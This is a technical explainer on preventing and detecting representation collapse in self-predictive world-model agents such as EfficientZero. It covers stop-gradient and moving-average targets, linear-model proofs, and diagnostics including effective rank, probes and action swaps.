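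Their own agents add a single loss to an existing model-free agent. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and the encoded next latent state. The agents have no projector, predictor head, reward model or planning, so fewer other components can hide the effect of the prediction target.

Ni and colleagues first used MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the agent learns to move one of four bodies: a two-legged walker, a cheetah, a four-legged ant or a humanoid. The agent receives measurements of the body instead of images, from 17 numbers for the walker to 376 for the humanoid. The encoder turns these into a latent state of 50 numbers. They estimated the rank of the latent states from batches of 512 observations, and initialised the encoders so that this rank started at its maximum of 50.

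The trainable target produced lower rank and lower returns than the detached and moving-average targets on all four bodies. Rank generally fell more for bodies with more measurements. Ni and colleagues repeated the experiment with two losses that compare probability distributions instead of single vectors. The trainable target again lowered returns, but rank fell less.

These results show that squared distance can work with a detached target and no heads. The same distance failed in SPR, so that failure must have depended on something else in SPR, such as its images or its network. The MuJoCo results are also stronger evidence than SPR's scores alone that collapse explains poor returns, because rank and return fell together, but they don't prove that the lower rank caused the lower return.

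The second comparison separated the detached target from the moving average. Ni and colleagues used 20 tasks, with nine runs each, from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only a 7 by 7 patch of its surroundings and gets a reward only when it completes the task. Because one view does not show everything the agent needs, the encoder was an LSTM that summarises the history of observations in 128 numbers.

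Here only the moving-average target preserved the rank over training. The rank fell with a detached target and fell further with a trainable one. It also fell in an agent with no auxiliary loss, so the consistency loss is not always the cause of the decline. Ni and colleagues point out that their theory, which covers simple linear networks, applies equally to detached and moving-average targets and does not predict this difference.

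Rare rewards are a plausible reason, since MuJoCo gives a reward at every step and MiniGrid almost never does. This would agree with Schwarzer and colleagues' suggestion about SPR. But the two experiments also differ in encoder, underlying agent and observation type, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reward frequency.

The combined MiniGrid results compare the targets by the rank of the latent states, not by return. A moving-average target kept the latent states more varied, but the results don't show that this helped the agent solve more tasks. Ni and colleagues recommend trying a moving-average target first, but call their advice preliminary. None of their experiments used images like those Atari agents receive.

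### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Two later studies outside reinforcement learning tested similar choices in much larger networks. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains language models to predict their own next latent state as well as the next word. Removing the stop-gradient from the latent target lowered the losses on held-out text by about 0.02, but did not make the latent states better at predicting later words. On an arithmetic puzzle and a path-finding task, the stop-gradient was essential for high accuracy. A slightly lower loss therefore does not show that a trainable target is better. Training with the stop-gradient also required fewer backward passes through the network.

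Zhao, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning*, studied robots that learn from recorded demonstrations. Two of EfficientZero's creators, Weirui Ye and Yang Gao, are among the authors. Their model predicts both the demonstrated actions and the latent states of future video frames. They compared a moving-average target with a baseline that had no protection against collapse:

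| | No protection | Moving average |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 1.03 | 76.8 |
| Success on LIBERO | 69.95% | 94.05% |
| Success on LIBERO-Plus | 2.18% | 30.43% |

Effective rank is a version of rank that gives little weight to directions with little variation. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and LIBERO-Plus repeats them with changes such as new lighting or camera positions. The model without protection completed 70% of the ordinary tasks but failed almost completely when the scenes changed. A policy can therefore work in familiar conditions even when effective rank is very low.

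The result also shows that a task loss does not always prevent collapse. The encoder received gradient from the action loss in these runs, and the effective rank still fell to about 1. Copying demonstrations is a different task from earning rewards, but the action loss gives feedback at every step, which a sparse reward does not. The only baseline was unprotected, so the experiment supports using a moving average over no protection but provides little evidence on how a moving average compares with a detached target.

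Even with a moving-average target, the encoder lost information about movement during training, though it still told different scenes apart. Zhao and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the latent states came from change over time within a 16-frame clip, and this share shrank quickly. They argue that backgrounds and other static features are easier to predict than movement, and that a slowly changing target does not stop the encoder from favouring them.

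### What speaks for each target

There is little reason to use a trainable target in an agent like EfficientZero. It lowered scores in SPR and returns in MuJoCo, and it needs the most memory. It makes more sense when another loss forces the latent state to keep the details of the observation. For example, DeepMDP, which predates SPR, used a trainable target and added an observation-reconstruction loss to prevent collapse.

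For Atari with two hours of play, the evidence favours a detached target. SPR performed best with one when it used image augmentation, and its projection and prediction heads, cosine loss and five-step unroll resemble EfficientZero's. EfficientZero, however, performed about as well without augmentation. A detached target also doesn't lag behind the online network and has no decay rate to tune.

A moving average is the safer first choice when rewards are rare or when the encoder has to summarise a long history, because it was the only option that preserved the rank in MiniGrid. BYOL's lead over SimSiam after 800 passes suggests that a moving average may also help in long training. If an agent already has the second copy of the weights, researchers can test both options by running it with $\tau=0$ and $\tau=0.99$ on the same tasks. They should compare the results by return, not by the consistency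 loss.

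## Why stopping the gradient can prevent collapse

The collapsed solution still has the lowest possible loss when the target is detached, so a stop-gradient can prevent collapse only by changing how the parameters move during training. Their path is too complicated to calculate for a deep network, but can be derived in a few lines of algebra for small linear models.

### A model with one weight

Suppose each observation is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, and the present observation $x$ and the next one $y$ have correlation $r$. The encoder multiplies an observation by $w$, and the predictor multiplies the latent state by $p$. This predictor stands for everything that turns the present latent state into a prediction, which in EfficientZero includes both the dynamics function and the predictor head. The expected squared error is

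$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[(pwx-wy)^2\big]=w^2(p^2-2pr+1)$$

The best predictor is $p=r$, which leaves an error of $w^2(1-r^2)$. Unless the next observation is perfectly predictable, the only way to reduce this error further is to shrink $w$, and $w=0$ is complete collapse.

With a trainable target, training follows the full gradient. If the steps are very small and the predictor stays at its optimum,

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-2w(p^2-2pr+1)=-2(1-r^2)\,w$$

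where $t$ is the number of updates times the learning rate. With a stop-gradient, only the gradient through the prediction remains:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-2wp(p-r)=0\quad\text{at } p=r$$

| Correlation $r$ | Rate of shrinkage, trainable target | $w$ left at $t=1$ | $w$ left at $t=5$ | $w$ left with a stop-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 68% | 15% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 1.92 | 15% | 0.007% | 100% |

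An encoder with a separate weight for each feature would lose its least predictable features first, so a trainable target causes dimensional collapse before complete collapse. The full gradient has one part that reaches $w$ through the prediction, $2wp(p-r)$, and another that reaches it through the target, $2w(1-pr)$. At the optimum the first part is zero, so all of the shrinkage comes from the second. The stop-gradient prevents collapse by removing that second part.

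The result carries over to linear networks with many weights. *Understanding self-supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (Tian, Chen and Ganguli, 2021) analysed a linear version of BYOL and SimSiam. Without the stop-gradient, every encoder weight goes to zero if the random changes to the pictures affect all input directions. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) later proved, with fewer assumptions, that linear models with neither a stop-gradient nor a moving average always collapse.

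At $r=1$ the rate of shrinkage is zero, so collapse requires something the model cannot predict. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, found the same pattern in a classification problem, where training matches the codes of images to learnable codes of their class labels. Their model keeps the classes apart when every sample fits its class, but a few samples that fit no class consistently make it collapse slowly after an early period of good performance. In a neural network they trained on handwritten digits, training accuracy also rose and then fell, while the loss kept falling. When they added a linear projection and a stop-gradient, accuracy stayed high and the label codes stopped approaching each other. They tested this in a single run of 200 passes through the data, and they caution that a rare collapse remains possible.

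### A predictor above or below its optimum

The stop-gradient leaves $w$ unchanged only if the predictor is exactly right. For a positive $r$, the formula $-2wp(p-r)$ implies that $w$ grows when $p$ is between 0 and $r$, and shrinks when $p$ is above $r$ or negative. A predictor that is too weak makes predictions that are too small, and because training holds the target fixed, a larger $w$ seems to correct them. A predictor that is too strong has the opposite effect.

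The predictor is learning at the same time. If its learning rate is $\alpha$ times the encoder's, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-2\alpha w^2(p-r)$$

A small $w$ makes the predictor slow, since it then receives very small inputs. A predictor that starts too high therefore has to come down before $w$ vanishes. Combining the two equations shows that $w^2-p^2/\alpha$ never changes, a relation that Tian and colleagues derived for their image model. It determines where training ends. For a starting weight of $w=0.5$:

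| Starting $p$ | Predictor speed $\alpha$ | Final $w$ if $r=0.9$ | Final $w$ if $r=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.03 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The third row shows complete collapse despite the stop-gradient, and a faster predictor prevents it. This fits the BYOL experiments in which a higher learning rate for the predictor prevented collapse with a detached target. Dreamer-CDP, a later world-model agent, also uses a faster-learning predictor. *Learning Macroscopic Dynamics without Reconstructing Microscopic States* (2026) instead alternates between training the encoder for one pass through the data, against a frozen copy of itself, and training the transition model for one pass to catch up.

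When the predictor is very fast, the predictable feature hardly grows, as the first two rows show. Tian and colleagues tested the extreme case on STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, by calculating the best linear predictor at every training step instead of learning it. Accuracy was 41%, compared with 74 to 75% for a predictor trained in the ordinary way. They estimated the best predictor from running averages, so errors in the estimate may explain part of the gap. Another calculated predictor did better than the trained one, at about 77%. It used the same directions as the features, and its strength in each direction grew with the square root of the features' variance there.

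MuZero and EfficientZero also apply weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. In the model of Tian and colleagues, the network can keep a feature only if the decay is at most $r/4$, in the model's own units. This limit is 0.225 for $r=0.9$ and 0.05 for $r=0.2$, so strong decay removes the less predictable features first, just as a trainable target does. A little decay still helped on STL-10, where accuracy was 74.5% with it and 70.6% without. Tian and colleagues explain that decay reduces the influence of the starting weights, on which the final $w$ in the table above depends.

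### Why features cannot merge

When a model has several features, they can also collapse by becoming copies of each other, even if none of them shrinks. In *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) proved that a stop-gradient and an optimal predictor together prevent this in a linear model.

They consider an environment with a finite number of states and a fixed policy. A matrix $\Phi$ holds the encoder's output, with one row for each state and one column for each of $k$ features. A $k\times k$ matrix $P$ predicts the next latent state from the present one. They assume that $P$ is always the best possible predictor for the current $\Phi$, and that $\Phi$ follows the stop-gradient update in infinitely small steps. They prove that $\Phi^\top\Phi$ then stays constant (Theorem 1).

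Each entry of $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is the inner product of two features, which is the sum of the product of their values over all states. The diagonal entries are the features' squared lengths, and the off-diagonal entries measure the overlap between different features. If none of these entries can change, no feature can shrink to zero, and two different features cannot become the same.

The proof takes three lines. Write $A=\Phi P$ for the predictions and $G$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $A$. Then:

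1. Because $P$ is optimal, the gradient with respect to $P$ is zero: $\Phi^\top G=0$.
2. The stop-gradient update moves the features by $\dot\Phi=-GP^\top$, where the dot means the rate of change.
3. Therefore $\Phi^\top\dot\Phi=-\Phi^\top G P^\top=0$, and so $\frac{d}{dt}(\Phi^\top\Phi)=\dot\Phi^\top\Phi+\Phi^\top\dot\Phi=0$.

The first line is a familiar property of least-squares fitting. When the fit is as good as possible, its remaining errors are perpendicular to every input, because otherwise the fit could use that input to improve. Here the inputs are the features. In the second line, the update only combines these errors, so each feature moves perpendicular to itself and to all the others. A vector that moves perpendicular to itself turns without changing length. With a trainable target, the update has a second part that comes through the target, and this part need not be perpendicular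 to the features.

Tang and colleagues extend the argument from squared distance to other losses, including the cosine with a small constant added to its denominator, which is close to the form EfficientZero uses.

To check both conditions, they generated 100 random decision processes with 20 states each and trained two features that started perpendicular. With an optimal predictor and a stop-gradient, the features stayed almost exactly perpendicular over 500 small updates. The features began to align when the gradient could flow into the target or when random noise disturbed the predictor, and more noise made the alignment worse. The runs are short, so they show only the beginning of a collapse.

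The theorem does not fully preserve the rank defined earlier, because that rank is computed after subtracting the average latent state. A feature with the same value in every state can have nonzero length, but it carries no information. At most one of a set of independent features can be constant in this way, so $k$ features that start out independent keep a rank of at least $k-1$. With a single feature, this bound is zero, so the theorem does not rule out collapse. For example, in an environment with two states that stays in its current state with probability 0.9, a single feature converges from almost any start to the same value in both states. This is complete collapse, even though the feature's length never changes.

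### What the encoder learns

Tang and colleagues work out where features that can only turn end up when transitions are symmetric, meaning that going from one state to another is as likely as going back. They also assume that all states are equally common in the data and that the features start perpendicular to each other, with length 1.

The answer involves the eigenvectors of the transition matrix, the table that gives the probability of each next state from each current state. An eigenvector is a feature whose expected next value is its present value times a constant, the eigenvalue $\lambda$. In the two-state environment, the feature with values 1 and −1 is an eigenvector with $\lambda = 0.9-0.1=0.8$. For eigenvectors that average zero, $\lambda$ is the correlation between the present and next values, so it corresponds to $r$ in the one-weight model.

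Theorem 6 of Tang and colleagues shows that the sum of the squared entries of the best predictor never falls during training. This sum is highest when the features span the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest $|\lambda|$. A stop-gradient therefore also favours predictable features, but the encoder reaches them by rotating, without having to shrink the others. In their simulations, the sum rose smoothly with symmetric transitions. With asymmetric transitions, it sometimes dipped but usually ended far above its starting value.

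The features can settle on eigenvectors that don't have the highest score. Tang and colleagues give an example with two states and one feature, where the environment switches state with probability 0.9. The leading eigenvector, with $\lambda=1$, has the same value in both states, and the other, with $\lambda=-0.8$, has opposite values. The score is $1$ at the first eigenvector and $0.64$ at the second, but it drops to zero in between. They state that a feature starting near the second eigenvector ends at one of the points where the score is zero. This contradicts their own theorem, which implies that the score cannot fall from about 0.64 to 0. Under their equation for $\dot\Phi$, the feature instead settles on the second eigenvector, as it does for a little under half of all starting directions. This is the better outcome for an agent, since only the second eigenvector distinguishes the two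 states.

A three-state example shows a more serious problem. The environment moves from either state 1 or state 2 to state 2 or 3 with equal probability, and it always moves from state 3 to state 1. States 1 and 2 have the same future, so a feature used to predict the future should have the same value in both. States 2 and 3 have the same past, so a feature that is easy to predict should have the same value in those two. The encoder supplies both the input and the target of the prediction, and one set of features cannot meet both requirements. In simulation, the score hardly moved from its starting value.

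Tang and colleagues therefore propose training two encoders together. One predictor maps the first encoder's output for the present state to the second encoder's output for the next state, and another does the reverse. Each prediction has a stop-gradient on its target. The same proof shows that neither encoder loses features, and on the three-state example the corresponding score rose steadily. On DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in a three-dimensional world, two-way prediction did about as well overall as forward prediction alone. It raised the human-normalised score by up to 0.4 on some tasks and lowered it on others, with three runs per task.

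### Actions, histories and moving averages

The predictor in the theorem does not receive the agent's action, whereas EfficientZero's dynamics function does. Ni and colleagues closed this gap in their Theorem 3, where a linear encoder reads a fixed number of recent observations and actions, and a linear predictor takes the next action as an additional input. If the predictor is always at its optimum, the inner products between the columns of the encoder's weight matrix stay constant, whether the target is detached or a moving average.

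The proof also holds for a moving-average target, or even a frozen random one, because the errors of a least-squares fit are perpendicular to its inputs whatever the target is. The theory therefore does not predict the difference in rank seen in MiniGrid. It also gives no reason to prefer a good target to a bad one, though the choice affects what the encoder learns. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, the score improved much less with a frozen target than with one that followed the encoder.

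Ni and colleagues tested the theorem on two small problems, the hill-climbing task MountainCar and load-unload, a task in which the agent cannot observe everything it needs. They trained two features from 100 random starts. Overlap between the features stayed several orders of magnitude smaller with a detached or moving-average target than with a trainable one. However, the theorem is about the weights, not the latent states. If the weights turn towards inputs that barely change, the latent states will vary less even though the weight matrix keeps its rank.

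They also show that when outcomes are random, training with a stop-gradient leaves an encoder and predictor unchanged if they correctly predict the average next latent state. With a trainable target, training may still change them, because it can lower the loss by making the next latent state less variable. In the one-weight model, this is the difference between the two formulas at $p=r$.

Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, give each action its own predictor and ask how that changes the features. The guarantee against collapse still holds. To find out which features the encoder prefers, they need stronger assumptions: the policy chooses all actions equally often, transitions are symmetric for every action, and all actions share the same eigenvectors. A feature then has one eigenvalue $\lambda_a$ for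 each action $a$. Without knowledge of the action, training prefers features with a large squared average of $\lambda_a$. With it, training prefers a large average of $\lambda_a^2$, and the two are related by

$$\text{average of }\lambda_a^2=(\text{average of }\lambda_a)^2+\text{variance of }\lambda_a$$

The additional variance term favours features that respond differently to different actions. Take the two-by-two board with a single counter from the earlier collapse example. If the column is coded as −1 or 1, the action that changes the column multiplies this feature by −1, and the action that changes the row multiplies it by 1. These average to 0, so a predictor that ignores actions cannot predict the column at all, and the same is true of the row. Training with such a predictor instead favours a constant feature and a checkerboard feature, which every move flips. Both features have the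 same values at bottom left and top right, so the encoder cannot distinguish those positions. With one predictor per action, the column and the row are both perfectly predictable, and the encoder can keep them.

Using the action also helped in practice. Khetarpal and colleagues tested both losses in an agent on four MiniGrid tasks, with ten runs each. The version with actions did better on three tasks and equally well on the fourth. With a second agent on three classic control problems, it did better on two and equally well on the third.

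### How far the argument reaches

Real training takes steps of finite size. For a step of size $\eta$ with an optimal predictor, the same algebra gives

$$\Phi_{\text{new}}^\top\Phi_{\text{new}}=\Phi^\top\Phi+\eta^2\,\dot\Phi^\top\dot\Phi$$

The added term cannot make any feature shorter, but it can make features more alike. Suppose two perpendicular features of length 1 both move in the same new direction. After a step of length 0.1, the cosine between them is 0.01, but after a step of length 3 it is 0.9. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, alignment likewise grew with the learning rate. Small steps therefore approximate the theory reasonably well, but large ones can cause dimensional collapse even if the predictor is perfect.

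Keeping the predictor near its optimum is harder to guarantee. Tang and colleagues suggest that this roughly happens on its own because the predictor is often smaller than the encoder. EfficientZero does not fit that description well, since its predictor head is larger than its encoder.

A change in policy alters the transition probabilities, and so the features that the encoder moves towards. The inner products would still stay constant if the predictor adapted at once, because the perpendicular step in the proof holds separately at each moment. In practice, the predictor will lag for a while after each change.

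The theorem's bigger omission is the reward, value and policy losses, whose gradients can push features in any direction, including towards each other. Tang and colleagues and Ni and colleagues both leave the combination of losses as an open problem. The fall in rank in MiniGrid despite a detached target suggests that this combination matters.

The most general result for nonlinear networks is by Ponce and colleagues, who prove that if training with a stop-gradient or a moving average converges, then for all data except special cases, the solution is not one of the collapsed ones with zero loss. They also prove a conjecture from the BYOL paper that, with squared distance, these methods do not follow the gradient of any smooth function. A rising consistency loss therefore does not by itself mean that something is wrong.

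This guarantee is weaker than Theorem 1. It excludes exact collapse, but not near-collapse or dimensional collapse, and it applies only if training converges. When Ponce and colleagues trained a video model for 300,000 updates with each method, neither run appeared to converge, although accuracy improved for part of the training. For linear models, they showed that the resting points are generally stable, so training that starts near one stays near it. Yet some of their simulations whose input was a single number ended at a trivial solution. The starting point and the speed of the predictor determine whether this happens, as in the one-weight model.

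Even where the theorem holds exactly, it does not guarantee useful features. An encoder that never trains also keeps its inner products constant. The leading eigenvectors are the most predictable features of the environment, but the loss does not connect them with reward.

Khetarpal and colleagues constructed a third loss by subtracting the loss without actions from the loss with actions, so that the encoder keeps only what distinguishes one action from another. It has the same guarantee against collapse. They then trained four features on random environments with ten states and fitted the value of each state as a weighted sum of the features. The squared error was 6.3 for the loss without actions, 6.5 for the loss with actions and about 10,006 for the third. Most of that error probably arises because a constant feature behaves the same under every action, so the third loss discards it, and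 without a constant the sum cannot match the average value. But the agent also did poorly with the third loss on all four MiniGrid tasks, where it used neural networks. Khetarpal and colleagues attribute this to the subtraction, which rewards the encoder for removing features that predict what happens under the agent's own policy.

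## How to tell whether the latent states have collapsed

A consistency loss can fall because the model predicts better or because the encoder drops whatever was hard to predict, so a falling loss proves nothing about the latent states. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, compared two versions of LeWorldModel, a world model that plans towards a goal image without using rewards. One version had a penalty against collapse and the other did not. Without the penalty, the squared prediction error fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about 0.000002, while planning got much worse:

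| Task | Success with penalty | Success without penalty | Success of random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (push a T-shaped block into place) | 92% | 2% | 3% |
| TwoRoom (go through a door to a goal) | 88% | 40% | 30% |
| Reacher (bend a two-joint arm to a target pose) | 55.6% | 18% | 14% |
| Cube (move a cube with a robot arm) | 74% | 48% | 43% |

The last column comes from *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which covers tests on the same four tasks. The collapsed models did little better than random actions. Most of the figures from Min and colleagues come from a single set of 50 episodes, so only the large gaps mean much.

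The prediction loss can also fall sharply early in training while the latent states collapse. *JEPA Policy* (2026) trains a robot to imitate demonstrations and predict future latent states. In a version where the imitation loss sent no gradient to the encoder, the prediction loss fell by 97.7% in the first 1,000 steps. The effective rank of the latent states was 24 out of a possible 384, compared with 181 when the imitation loss also trained the encoder.

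The loss also cannot be used to rank runs against each other. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026) warns against treating errors from different runs as if they were on a common scale, because each run learns its own latent coordinates. In its experiments, the run with the lowest error was not consistently the best planner.

### A good loss with a poor rank

In the earlier example of a two-by-two board with one counter, the counter is in column $c$ and row $r$, each coded as −1 or 1. The agent can change the column, change the row or do nothing. A healthy encoder outputs $(c,\,r)$. A nearly collapsed one outputs $(c+0.1r,\;c-0.1r)$, which barely records the row.

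Suppose the dynamics function has learned everything about columns and nothing about rows. Its best prediction is then the average over the two rows:

| | Healthy encoder | Nearly collapsed encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding of top right | (1, 1) | (1.1, 0.9) |
| Encoding of bottom right | (1, −1) | (0.9, 1.1) |
| Prediction when the counter ends on the right | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Squared error | 1 | 0.02 |
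| Negative cosine between prediction and encoding | −0.71 | −0.995 |

Both models are equally ignorant of the row. The second has an almost perfect loss because its encoder has made the row almost invisible.

### Spread over a batch

The easiest check is to encode a few thousand observations from many different episodes and calculate the standard deviation of each number in the latent state across them. If all the standard deviations are near zero, the encoder has collapsed completely. Using the same observations at every checkpoint ensures that any change in the standard deviations comes from the encoder rather than the data.

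An encoder can shrink all its latent states without losing information, so a small standard deviation across them doesn't by itself show collapse. Dividing each latent state by its Euclidean length removes the effect of scale. The standard deviation of each entry should then be about $1/\sqrt{d}$, as in the SimSiam experiments, or 0.021 for EfficientZero's 2,304 entries. Latent states without negative entries fall below that even when they have not collapsed, so an earlier checkpoint is often a better reference.

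*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) also tracks the average cosine similarity between pairs of representations from a random sample of 2,048. This average approaches 1 when all the representations point in the same direction, whatever their length.

Neither measure detects the near-collapse in the board example. The nearly collapsed encoder's two numbers each have a standard deviation of about 1, but they vary together. The average cosine between different boards is −1/3 for both encoders.

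### Singular values and effective rank

The singular values $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix reveal numbers that vary together, and the effective rank turns them into a single figure:

$$p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j},\qquad \text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

If the variance is spread equally over $m$ directions, the effective rank is $m$. On the board, the healthy encoder has singular values of 1 and 1 and an effective rank of 2. The other encoder has singular values of 2 and 0.02 and an effective rank of 1.06. Both have an ordinary rank of 2. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) calls the second case soft collapse, because the representation is formally full-rank but effectively low-dimensional.

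Published figures are comparable only if the definitions match. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) computes effective rank from the singular values of the activation matrix instead of those of its covariance. When the activations average zero, these are proportional to the square roots of the variances. On the board, they would give an effective rank of 1.36 instead of 1.06. The paper measured UniZero, a relative of MuZero, while it learned several Atari games at once, and found that effective rank declined as performance collapsed. Figures also depend on sample size, because the rank computed from 256 observations can't exceed 255, however many dimensions the encoder uses.

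No single threshold marks collapse. The runs in *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* had effective ranks between 74 and 111 out of 192. *SADL* (2026) notes that exact rank zero is uncommon in training, and in one analysis it flagged runs whose effective rank was below half that of a healthy run at the same epoch. A relative rule like this suits most agents, because the latent states for a simple game may need only a few directions.

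Effective rank also says nothing about what the directions contain. An encoder that recorded screen flicker in a hundred independent ways would score well.

### Prediction error relative to distance

A squared error of 0.02 is small if latent states typically lie 4 apart and large if they lie 0.01 apart. The next check therefore divides the error by the average squared distance between the encodings of two random observations:

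$$\text{relative error}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat s_{t+1}-s_{t+1}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s_i-s_j\rVert^2}$$

Dividing the mean squared prediction error by the average squared distance between two random latent states helps show whether the loss has fallen only because all the states shrank, since shrinking them reduces both quantities. The ratio is 0.5 for a model that always predicts the average state, because its error equals the variance and the average squared distance is twice the variance. If the states have collapsed exactly, both quantities are zero and the ratio is undefined.

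With a cosine loss, one can check for collapse by comparing each prediction with the targets of other examples in the batch. A loss of −0.98 is little evidence against collapse if these mismatched pairs score −0.97.

Successive observations are similar, so a model that copies its input can also achieve a low ratio. Dividing the squared prediction error by $\lVert s_{t+1}-s_t\rVert^2$ instead shows whether the model predicts better than copying would.

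This check does not detect dimensional collapse. The relative error on the board is 0.25 with the healthy encoder and 0.005 with the nearly collapsed one. The worse encoder looks fifty times better because the row contributes almost nothing to either the error or the distance.

### Swapping the action

A planner chooses between actions, so the prediction has to change when the action does. The simplest test is to keep the latent state fixed, replace the recorded action with another and measure how far the prediction moves. On the board, under the nearly collapsed encoder, replacing "do nothing" with "change column" moves the prediction by a squared distance of 8, but replacing "do nothing" with "change row" doesn't move the prediction at all. Averaging over all pairs of actions would hide the second result.

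Radha and Goktas (2026), in *UWM-JEPA*, used swaps to test whether two models could imagine the motion of a simulated object. Each model received a sequence of actions and had to predict, without seeing the outcome, whether the object's hidden velocity would be positive five steps later:

| Actions supplied | UWM-JEPA | LSTM model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 77.0% | 53.0% |
| None | 73.3% | 53.0% |
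| Shuffled | 68.5% | 53.0% |
| Wrong | 63.9% | 53.0% |

The LSTM model gave the same answer for all 500 test examples. UWM-JEPA used the actions, but only after Radha and Goktas trained it on simulated outcomes of randomly chosen actions. When they trained it on recorded futures alone, the part of its dynamics that depends on the action was about 3% as large as the rest. They explain that the recorded future already contains the effect of the action, so a model can match it without using the action input.

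A prediction can also depend on the action in the wrong way. Wang and colleagues held a recorded state and its successor fixed and searched for a nearby action that gave a lower prediction error than the real one. They found such actions in all four tasks, but when they executed them in the simulator, the outcomes were farther from the recorded one.

A stricter version needs a simulator that can return to a saved state. Min and colleagues ran $K$ action sequences from one state, encoded the real outcomes $z_j$ and compared them with the predictions $p_j$. With bars for averages over the sequences, the error splits exactly into two parts:

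$$\frac1K\sum_j\lVert p_j-z_j\rVert^2=\lVert\bar p-\bar z\rVert^2+\frac1K\sum_j\lVert(p_j-\bar p)-(z_j-\bar z)\rVert^2$$

The error has two parts, a mistake common to all actions and a mistake in the differences between them. The common part made up 62 to 89% of the error in LeWorldModel, and it was the larger part in 14 of 16 combinations of four other models and four tasks. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the differences between actions improved the model's ranking of candidate plans more than correcting only the common part did. In a separate test of LeWorldModel, correcting the common part worked better on two tasks. The size of each part is therefore a poor guide to how much it harms planning.

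### Decoding each unrolled step

The most direct check is to try to recover something known, such as the screen or the position of a ball, from the latent state. This check has to cover the unrolled states as well as the encoded ones, because the search uses both.

EfficientZero's decoder test, which revealed latent drift in Atari, did this with whole screens. Ye and colleagues built the decoder as a mirror of the encoder, with the same layers in reverse order and deconvolutions, which enlarge an image, in place of convolutions. With the agents' weights frozen, they applied it to the current latent state and to the next five unrolled states:

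| Latent state | Without the consistency loss | With the consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Current, from the encoder | screen recovered well | screen recovered well |
| One to five steps ahead, from the dynamics function | screen not recovered | basic screen recovered |

If the encoder had collapsed, the decoder would have received the same input for every screen and drawn the same picture each time. The decoder succeeds on current states, so both encoders kept the contents of the screen. It begins to fail when the dynamics function produces the states, so the problem is latent drift. Ye and colleagues likewise describe "distributional shifts" between encoded and predicted states.

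A second decoder, trained on the unrolled states, could show whether those states had lost the information or only stored it in another form. Ye and colleagues present their results as pictures and report no error values, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

A decoder can make an encoder look better than it is by amplifying tiny differences between latent states. In the board example, the decoder can recover the row exactly by multiplying the difference between the two numbers by five, even though the encoder has nearly collapsed. Decoding the whole screen also gives little weight to small objects, so a reconstruction of Pong can leave out the ball and still get almost every pixel right.

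Probes address the second problem by predicting one chosen quantity. Radha and Goktas trained a linear probe to read the hidden state of a simulated system from a latent state. They scored it with $R^2$, the share of variation explained, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The table gives the loss in $R^2$ when they replaced the encoding of the real future with a prediction:

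| Steps ahead | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UWM-JEPA | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| LSTM model | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The two models scored almost the same, 0.90 and 0.89, on a separate probe of encoded observations, so the difference arose in the prediction. The LSTM model had trained only on predictions five steps ahead, which explains why it recovered at step 5. Checking only that step would have missed its failure at steps 1 and 3.

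A probe can also find problems that effective rank doesn't reveal. In the same study, a simple feed-forward model had adequate effective rank, but the average probe $R^2$ was only 0.02.

*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) sets out conditions for a fair probe. The model stays frozen, the probe is simple, and the test data are new. A score counts only if it beats baselines such as a model trained on shuffled targets. Probing the raw observation also helps. In one of the paper's experiments, a linear probe recovered the relevant quantities from the image with an $R^2$ of about 0.85, so the model caused their absence from the latent state. A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe couldn't find the information, which may still be in the latent state.

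### Static collapse

An encoder can pass the spread and rank checks by encoding the background. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) call this static collapse in *Motion-Guided Contrastive Regularization for Latent World Models*. In the Cube task, they replaced everything more than a metre from the camera with a photograph, using a different one for each episode and keeping it fixed throughout. They left the robot, the cube and the effects of actions unchanged.

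They trained LeWorldModel on both versions with identical settings. They then froze the encoder and trained small networks to read positions from its latent states:

| | LeWorldModel, plain | LeWorldModel, photographs | With their added loss, plain | With their added loss, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning success | 74% | 52% | 76% | 78% |
| Error in robot position | 2.7 cm | 13.0 cm | 0.6 cm | 3.6 cm |
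| Error in cube position | 1.3 cm | 10.5 cm | 0.6 cm | 5.1 cm |

An attempt succeeds if the cube ends within 4 cm of its goal, so an error of 10.5 cm makes the latent state nearly useless for placing it. The 52% success rate overstates what the model can do, because it includes attempts in which the cube started close enough to the goal to count as a success. Each success rate comes from 50 attempts.

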